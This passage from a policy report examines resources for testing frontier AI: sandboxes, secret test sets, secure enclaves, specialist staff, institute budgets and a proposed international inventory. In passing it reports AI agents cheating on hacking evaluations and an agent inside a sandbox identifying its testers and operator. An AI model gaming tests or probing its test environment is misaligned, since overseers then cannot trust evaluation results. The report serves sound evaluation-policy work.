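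The institute could have prevented this by cutting off internet access, but that would have made the test less realistic. The scarce resource is an environment that is both realistic and closed, such as a convincing imitation of the internet with no connection to the real one. Skilled engineers have to build it and keep improving it as the models improve.

A sandbox can also reveal information to the agent inside it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw had, from inside a sandbox, identified the organisation running it, inferred its human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model may behave differently when it has information about who is testing it, so such leaks can make test results unreliable even if nobody is harmed.

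In October 2026, AISI published an update on its test security that described recent improvements and remaining work. So three years after its founding, AISI was still building this resource, despite having more money and better access than most evaluators.

An evaluator that holds a copy of a closed model's weights becomes a target for thieves, so its security has to work against human intruders too. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October 2026 that even the AI companies lacked security that would stop a hostile state from stealing their models, according to Butcher. If that is right, few evaluators could safely keep the weights themselves. The British government has begun a joint research programme on the problem with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *Secure AI infrastructure*.

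### Tests that developers have not seen

A published test loses value because its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then score well by reproducing those answers. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known test without copying any of it.

Evaluators respond by keeping some tests secret. The company Scale AI and the US centre built the chemistry test, DualChem, as a secret test and withheld its data. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The test covers "dual-use" chemistry, knowledge that could serve a good or a harmful purpose. Models were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell,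 but they did not.

NIST has started a broader service of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. It grades models on data that only NIST holds, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

Secret tests are scarce mainly because experts have to write and check them. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build similar tests in any field the government cared about. Scale sells such tests, so it has an interest in making the work sound easy, but the claim is plausible for written questions. A government could buy many more tests of this kind without waiting for a new technology or a foreign partner.

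Secret test questions also have to be replaced, because using them can expose them. When an evaluator sends them to a closed model through the developer's interface, they pass through the developer's computers, and the evaluator has no easy way to check a promise not to look. An AI test becomes less trustworthy with each additional company that sees it, whereas nuclear measurements such as Marviken's remain just as useful when more countries see them. This gives institutes a reason to keep their best AI tests from one another as well.

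Keeping a test secret prevents only some kinds of cheating. A model can still look for a shortcut to a high score, so someone also has to read the records of what it did. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the people who operate the machine. It lets an evaluator test a developer's model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the test. Its purpose differs from that of a sandbox, which keeps a model from reaching outsiders.

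A test in an enclave works roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test and on what results may leave the enclave.
2. The hardware issues a signed statement identifying the program that it has loaded. Each side checks that this is the program it approved.
3. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its questions. Only the enclave receives the keys.
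4. The enclave decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and releases only the agreed results.

In 2024, staff from Anthropic and AISI ran a small first trial with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software called PySyft for this purpose. Falcon, Wagh and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as a test of feasibility on cloud computers. The participants used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and part of a public set of biology questions. The trial showed that the steps could work, but it did not involve a secret model or secret questions.

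OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot that used a proprietary model and unreleased questions. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an independent evaluation organisation, each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The institute used its own questions, and AVERI used a set from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses.

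OpenMined calls this the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, a claim that also advertises its software. The model was a small, fast member of its family and far from the most capable available by 2026. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep Google out of computers in its own data centres. That may be reasonable, but an evaluator worried about the developer's honesty would probably prefer machines owned by someone else.

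The pilot used sets of questions, which are simpler to run in an enclave than agent tests. An agent test may need internet access, a simulated network and staff to watch for trouble, and each added connection is another way for secrets to leak. NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' data, which may show the method's limits.

An enclave can make a company more willing to grant access, because it reduces the risk of theft. It can also keep a secret test usable for longer. But the company still has to agree to the test, so an enclave would not have helped AISI while the White House was asking companies to withhold their models.

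### Specialists

An evaluator needs machine-learning engineers to run a test and experts in the subject being tested to design and interpret it. For example, a biologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and a security specialist can distinguish a serious break-in from a trick that succeeds only in a simulation. Few people have this expertise and also understand AI models, and companies compete for them.

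AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now reports more than 100 technical staff, with experience from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it attracted leading people despite paying less than private companies. But they also call technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against stretching them too thinly.

Irving has left the post of chief scientist at the institute, and its leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, but *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) lists Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as directors. Such turnover is normal for a young organisation and is weak evidence of a shortage.

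The evidence from the United States is stronger. In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of starting, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since. The Associated Press reported other departures as well. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

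Nuclear laboratories worry about experts retiring, whereas an AI institute can lose mid-career specialists to a company or a political dispute. A shortage can therefore appear within months, but it can also ease as quickly because many of these people still work in the field and could return.

Institutes can also use outside experts. The US centre relied on Scale's researchers and reviewers for DualChem, and AISI worked with the security company Irregular on tests of hacking ability. Britain has a sizeable AI assurance industry to draw on, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number of jobs in and around it at 12,500. But the employers range from think tanks to commercial assessors, and most of the people who work for them probably could not design a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

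### What the institutes can spend

The British institute, AISI, is much better funded than the American one. It reports £66 million a year and a long-term funding commitment. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). How much this adds each year depends on how long the money has to last. Over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year.

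The US centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget by the Associated Press's estimate. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money for NIST, gives the same figure as part of $55 million for NIST's work on AI. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* gives a slightly higher figure, $11 million, and describes a plan to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 financial year.

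Even the larger sum may be too small. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The British figure suggests that this is realistic for a body that tests several companies' models and does its own research. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Obernolte at a hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), so lack of support in principle is not the main obstacle.

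AISI's yearly budget is more than ten times what the NEA's members together spend on all their current joint projects for cooling and containment. Yet money alone did not secure AISI's access to new models in September 2026. The leading developers are in the United States and under pressure from its government to co-operate, but the American centre has few resources to make use of that advantage.

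### The institutes' network

National institutes share some of their work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that the United Kingdom became the co-ordinator. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside industry and civil society groups (AI Security Institute, 2026).

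The network has run three joint tests.

| Results | Who ran it | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Whether different teams get the same results from one model on standard tests |
| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
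| July 2025 | Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information; the United Kingdom led tests on cybersecurity | How to test agents |

In the 2024 exercise, the three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, on public tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Technical staff met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long they could be. They also ran the model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. Small differences in settings or software can change a score, so two institutes may disagree about a model even if both have tested it competently.

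Each participant in the language tests could contribute something the others lacked. Australia, for example, drew on researchers at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants included every current member of the network except the United States.

Members divided the work further in the agent tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The fraud and leakage part covered nine languages. The teams examined how safely the models behaved as agents and how well models could judge an agent's behaviour. They were mainly looking for problems with the method, so the results are weak evidence of which model was safer.

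In these exercises, members shared methods and staff time, which they could easily offer. The 2024 exercise used a model and questions that were already public, so nobody had to share anything scarce. The joint tests are therefore much less demanding than the NEA's joint projects.

Pairs of institutes have sometimes cooperated more closely. In 2024 Britain and the United States jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. The two countries had agreed in 2024 to share access to models and move experts between their institutes, but the agreement did not prevent the White House's request two years later.

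The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants to help evaluators outside government. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to the trusted use of advanced AI. Advice on methods will be useful to them, but it does not give them early access to a model or a secure place to run it.

### What counts of computing power leave out

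Compute is the easiest testing resource to count, because it consists of chips in buildings. The OECD and academic researchers have estimated how much AI computing capacity different countries have, and other researchers keep lists of large clusters of linked chips. These counts help compare countries' industrial strength, but they are a poor measure of how much testing anyone can do.

The £1.5 billion value of Britain's public compute programme, for example, does not show how many hours are available for tests, and other users also want the machines. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million hours of processor time, equivalent to about 7,600 chips running continuously for a year. This shows strong demand but does not prove that evaluators lacked compute, because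 applicants may ask for more than they need and the fund responded by doubling the supply for the start-ups it supports.

A count of a country's chips can also mislead about its capacity to test AI. A country with few chips can test a closed model through the developer's interface, but no country can test that model without the developer's permission, however many chips it has. The count also leaves out whether a cluster is secure enough to protect a frontier model's weights from theft, and whether anyone there knows how to contain an agent.

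## Would an international inventory of AI testing resources help?

An inventory for AI testing would have to list chips, secure test environments, unpublished test questions, specialist teams and the agreements that let evaluators use companies' models. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an international inventory of this kind, though several people have made narrower proposals. The comparison with the NEA's lists also appears to be new.

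### What others have proposed

The closest precedents are national. NITRD, the American programme that co-ordinates federal computing research, publishes the *AI R&D Testbed Inventory*, which lists 40 federally funded sites and online environments for AI research. Users can search it by host, funder or subject, and NITRD invites them to report anything missing. Each entry gives a description and location, but the inventory has no field for how much time is available or when the funding ends, so it cannot be used to identify facilities at risk of closure.

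The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) recommends that American agencies catalogue their AI security staff, including skills and security clearances. It also recommends a reserve corps of outside experts whom the government could call up in a crisis. Even the faster routes into federal employment routinely take three to six months, while a crisis may require help within days. The proposal covers emergencies in one country, but an international inventory would also have to identify specialists before anyone urgently needs them.

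Other proposals concern the testing resources themselves. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), the closest of these to the NEA's reasoning, argues that countries with little capacity should be able to test AI safely without building an environment from scratch. Teams that share an environment could also reuse evidence about how well its safeguards worked and check only what is different about their own test.

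*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that states working together on AI safety may need to build and maintain shared computers, as they share the physics laboratory CERN. Sharing computers could save money and increase each side's trust in the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI companies pool compute for safety work, partly to help smaller developers.

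Nuclear comparisons are already common in AI policy, but they usually concern inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, likens co-operation between AI institutes to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also mentions that Britain and the United States planned in 2024 to exchange staff to draw on a "collective pool of expertise".

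### The argument and its weak points

The case for an inventory rests on five claims:

1. Some resources for testing AI are scarce.
2. Those who could share or fund them do not know where they are.
3. One country's budget decision can destroy something that other countries need.
4. Listing a resource leads several countries to support it.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost of keeping the list.

The claim about budget decisions is needed to justify a risk list like the NEA's, but not an inventory meant only to help institutes share what they have.

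Secure environments, unseen tests, specialists and access to models are scarce. Whether ordinary compute is scarce depends on the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours of processing on advanced AI chips for a study of speech recognition. In another project, a team led from Barcelona used one consumer-grade graphics chip to study AI models that analyse fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but their staff had no documented role in the design or analysis. According to Adan and colleagues, the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, so a list of available chips would not have helped them.

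The claim that potential partners cannot find the resources is weaker. The nuclear experts mostly knew where the large rigs were, and some worked beside them. Their lists were useful mainly for setting priorities and giving likely closure dates. The ten institutes in the AI network also know one another, so they would learn more from a list about which resources are available, and until when, than about which ones exist.

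Knowledge is patchier outside that circle, and sometimes inside a single government. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the public has little information about which Treasury offices will lead the department's new AI work or what capacity they have. The Institute for Law & AI warns that agencies without up-to-date information could compete for the same few experts during a crisis.

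The nuclear record, including the closure of Halden, strongly supports the claim about budget decisions. In AI the losses would be less complete, because software is easy to copy. If Britain closed AISI, other institutes could keep using the sandbox toolkit it has given away, but they would lose its team and probably its secret tests.

A more common loss in AI is the expiry of temporary funding or access, which resembles the end of a test rig's research contract. All twelve African projects ran on temporary resources, such as grants or free credits from cloud companies. The IrokoBench team, which built a set of tests in African languages, had to apply separately to five short-term sources. Repeating such work on new models would require more compute, but none of the five projects that measured models' abilities documented any beyond the current project. An AI risk list should therefore record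 when grants, credits and access agreements expire, as well as which institutes might close.

### Does a list bring support?

The claim that listing leads to support is the hardest to defend. The NEA's 2001 list brought support to PANDA and PKL because the CSNI could convene partners and the hosts would contribute, but SPES, which lacked a willing host, gained nothing from it. The AI institutes have run joint tests, but they do not appear to have an equivalent of the NEA's standard agreement and cost-sharing rule. Without these, an AI inventory would probably attract expressions of interest but little money.

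Shared support can also leave the weaker partner dependent. Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the network's three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the 2025 tests of agents, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

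The same is true of Canada, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Either country may have chosen its role. But the arrangement had a visible drawback in the agent tests, where the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the judge. Adan and colleagues argue that more resources on the same terms would not close this gap.

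Countries that join a PANDA project get the data and a say in the experiments without operating the facility themselves, which would be wasteful. The compilers of an AI inventory could ask for similar arrangements by recording, for each resource, who chooses the tests, who may repeat them and who may publish the results.

### What the list would cost

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* points out that collaboration takes staff time and capacity even when it needs no extra money. A rough estimate suggests that an inventory would cost little. If each of the ten network members assigned one specialist to it for a month every year, and a specialist costs £150,000 a year, upkeep would cost about £125,000 a year, or 0.2 per cent of AISI's annual budget.

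On the same assumptions, an institute would save about £300,000 by borrowing a test environment that would have taken four engineers six months to build. One such loan every two years would cover the cost of the list. The estimate excludes the time scarce specialists would spend answering questions and helping borrowers, which may be the larger expense.

### How AI resources differ from test rigs

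An evaluator that loses a cluster of chips can usually rent another within days, but there is no second PANDA to rent. The only computing resources the inventory should list are therefore machines with unusual security. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a computing facility for the US centre at SL-5, a security level intended to withstand the most capable state attackers, with national laboratories lending classified computers in the meantime. Such a facility would be expensive and slow to replace, which would make it more like a nuclear rig than a commercial data centre.

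An inventory cannot stop people from resigning. A team that takes years to form can dissolve in a month if a company hires its two senior members. According to CNAS (2025), technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* adds that federal pay is a fraction of what industry offers even to median AI specialists. A published list of names could help recruiters, so it would be safer to list what a team can do and how many people it needs to keep doing it. Governments could also pay outside experts to remain on call, as the Institute for Law & AI suggests.

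Companies own the leading AI models and most of the compute, and listing these in an inventory would not oblige the companies to share them. The nuclear experts faced this problem on a smaller scale. According to the NEA, in 2021 they usually left out equipment that companies owned and used mainly for their own industry, unless it was unique and relevant to a safety question. An AI inventory with the same rule would omit much of what evaluators need.

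An international inventory could list access agreements instead of models. Each entry would show who may test a company's models, whether testing happens before release, whether the developer switches off its filters, and when the agreement ends. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, though this is weak evidence that either would offer unreleased models to a shared pool. Security is an obstacle to wider access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce of developers, evaluators and security experts studying the risks.

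### Keeping the list current

A list of AI testing resources would be useless if it took four years to prepare, as the NEA's reviews did, but it does not have to take that long. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by staff of Chinese research institutions, rated 24 countries on 22 aspects of their readiness to govern advanced AI. It used evidence available up to 31 August 2026 and came out that November. Fewer than 40 per cent of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for testing whole systems and for red teaming, in which specialists deliberately look for ways to make a system fail.

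The survey was quick partly because it relied on public information, but only the owner of a resource knows when it is available. Each entry in an AI inventory should therefore expire after three months unless its owner confirms it. A short list with recent dates would be more useful than a long one that interns update every few years, as they did with the NEA's facilities database.

### Keeping the list from attackers

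A public list of places that hold secret model weights or dangerous biology tests would help thieves choose a target. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that shared infrastructure can reveal details of national systems to rivals, so even governments that want to co-operate may hesitate.

A confidential register would reduce this risk. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The NEA's facilities database is a modest precedent, since its public version left out contact details, according to *Nuclear Facilities in OECD Countries*. Access could also vary by membership. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests a core group of established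 institutes, associate members with access to selected shared resources, and observers.

The evaluators who know least about available resources are the least likely to see a restricted list. A better compromise would be to publish needs and keep assets confidential. An institute could announce that it needs an offline environment for testing agents for two weeks before a certain date, and owners could reply privately. A hostile government or an uncooperative developer might find it useful to learn what the institute cannot do, but they would not learn from the request where any resources are located.

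Starting with needs would also put questions that no existing resource can answer on the main list. The 2007 nuclear experts scored only existing facilities and had to report such questions separately. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute gives compatible advice. It says evaluators with limited resources should first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then begin with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. An inventory could require each request to name the decision and the result that would change it, so that resource owners would know why the request mattered.

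### Scoring three invented resources

The NEA's 2007 scoring method shows how easily a list could favour the wrong kind of resource. The three resources below and their ratings are invented. The resources are a general compute cluster, an isolated environment for testing agents, and a team of five biologists who design and interpret tests. As in 2007, each question's weight is its safety relevance multiplied by its rating for the state of knowledge.

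| Safety question | Weight | Compute cluster | Isolated environment | Biology team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model break into a company's network? | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 | Medium: 0.36 | High: 0.60 | Not rated |
| Can it help a novice make a biological weapon? | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 | Medium: 0.60 | Not rated | High: 1.00 |
| Will an agent evade its operators' control? | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 | Medium: 0.60 | High: 1.00 | Not rated |
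| Does a model follow safety rules in less common languages? | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Medium: 0.22 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Total | | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

The cluster ranks first because every test needs some compute, and the formula gives a high score to a resource that helps a little with everything. The biology team ranks last, even though nobody else in the example can do its work.

Two more ratings can correct this. Uniqueness is rated 1.0 if a resource has no substitute, 0.6 if partial substitutes exist and 0.3 if there are many. Replacement time is rated 1.0 if it exceeds a year, 0.6 if it is between a month and a year and 0.3 if it is shorter. Multiplying the original score by both ratings reverses the order.

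| | Compute cluster | Isolated environment | Biology team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 score | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Uniqueness | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Replacement time | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| New score | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Replacing a team that handles classified material could plausibly take more than a year. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the highest American security clearances can take six months to over a year, and the government would also have to find the biologists.

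The biology team's lead over the environment is less certain than its lead over the cluster. If the environment also had no substitute and took more than a year to rebuild, it would keep its full score of 1.60 and rank first. The cluster would return to the top, with 1.78, if it were the only cluster secure enough to hold a secret model and would take more than a year to replace. It would have the same number of chips either way, so an inventory that recorded only processing power would not show why the cluster should be protected.

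The original method already allows for substitutes, because a facility's importance is "low" if researchers can get the information in other ways. With that rating on all four questions, the cluster would score 0.89 and come last without any new factors. But raters would first have to decide that rentable compute counts as another way to get the information. Different panels might disagree about that, and separate ratings would make the disagreement visible.

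### Funding joint tests or placing duties on developers

Governments could pay for joint tests instead of an inventory. The tests would produce results directly, and organisers could look for resources as each test required them. This may work better for questions of method, such as why two institutes get different scores from the same model. Similarly, the nuclear experts wrote in 2021 that some fields need large co-ordinated programmes more than large facilities.

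A series of separate tests would do less to maintain a permanent team. Adan and colleagues consider project funding poorly suited to independent evaluation, because evaluators have to follow models through each update. They recommend multi-year funding, and that each participant have direct access to models and lead at least one part of every joint test. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but no documented compute of its own.

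Another option is to require developers by law to supply access, compute or money. This would address the shortage an inventory can do least about, which is access to closed models. It would also put the cost on the companies that profit from the models, much as NuScale had to provide evidence for its own reactor. But a government can enforce such a duty only against companies within its jurisdiction, and developers cannot judge their own products independently.

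Adan and colleagues treat free credits from a provider as giving an evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. A legal duty to provide support should therefore either prevent a company from cutting off an evaluator whose findings it dislikes or require the company to pay into a fund that someone else manages.

Of these measures, a duty to provide access would probably help safety testing the most, and an inventory the least. But a few institutes could start an inventory without new legislation.

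### A pilot with four institutes

A six-month pilot could involve the institutes of Britain, Singapore, Kenya and Canada. Britain and Singapore have led joint tests and run the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented record of running them. Each institute would submit five needs, giving a date for each and the decision that depends on it. Kenya, for example, might ask for a way to rerun its fraud tasks on new models and for an automated judge that works reliably in Kiswahili.

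Before seeing any offers, each institute would write down whom it would normally ask for help and when it expected to get it. An outside reviewer would keep these answers, because an institute that wanted the scheme to continue might later understate what it had already known. The institutes would then list confidentially what they could lend and on what terms, and a joint fund of perhaps £500,000 would pay for the use of these resources. The scheme's results could be compared with what the institutes had expected without it. The NEA's reviews lacked such a comparison because nobody recorded in advance what would happen to PANDA without a joint project.

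A reasonable threshold for success would be for the list to help meet five of the 20 needs. A need would count only if the institute could run the resulting test itself and got help either from an owner it had not named or at least a month earlier than it had expected. The pilot would be evidence against an inventory if fewer than two needs met this standard, or if owners let more than a quarter of the entries expire. If the institutes found suitable resources but the owners refused to share them, better information would not solve the problem, and governments should put the money into joint tests or legislate for access.
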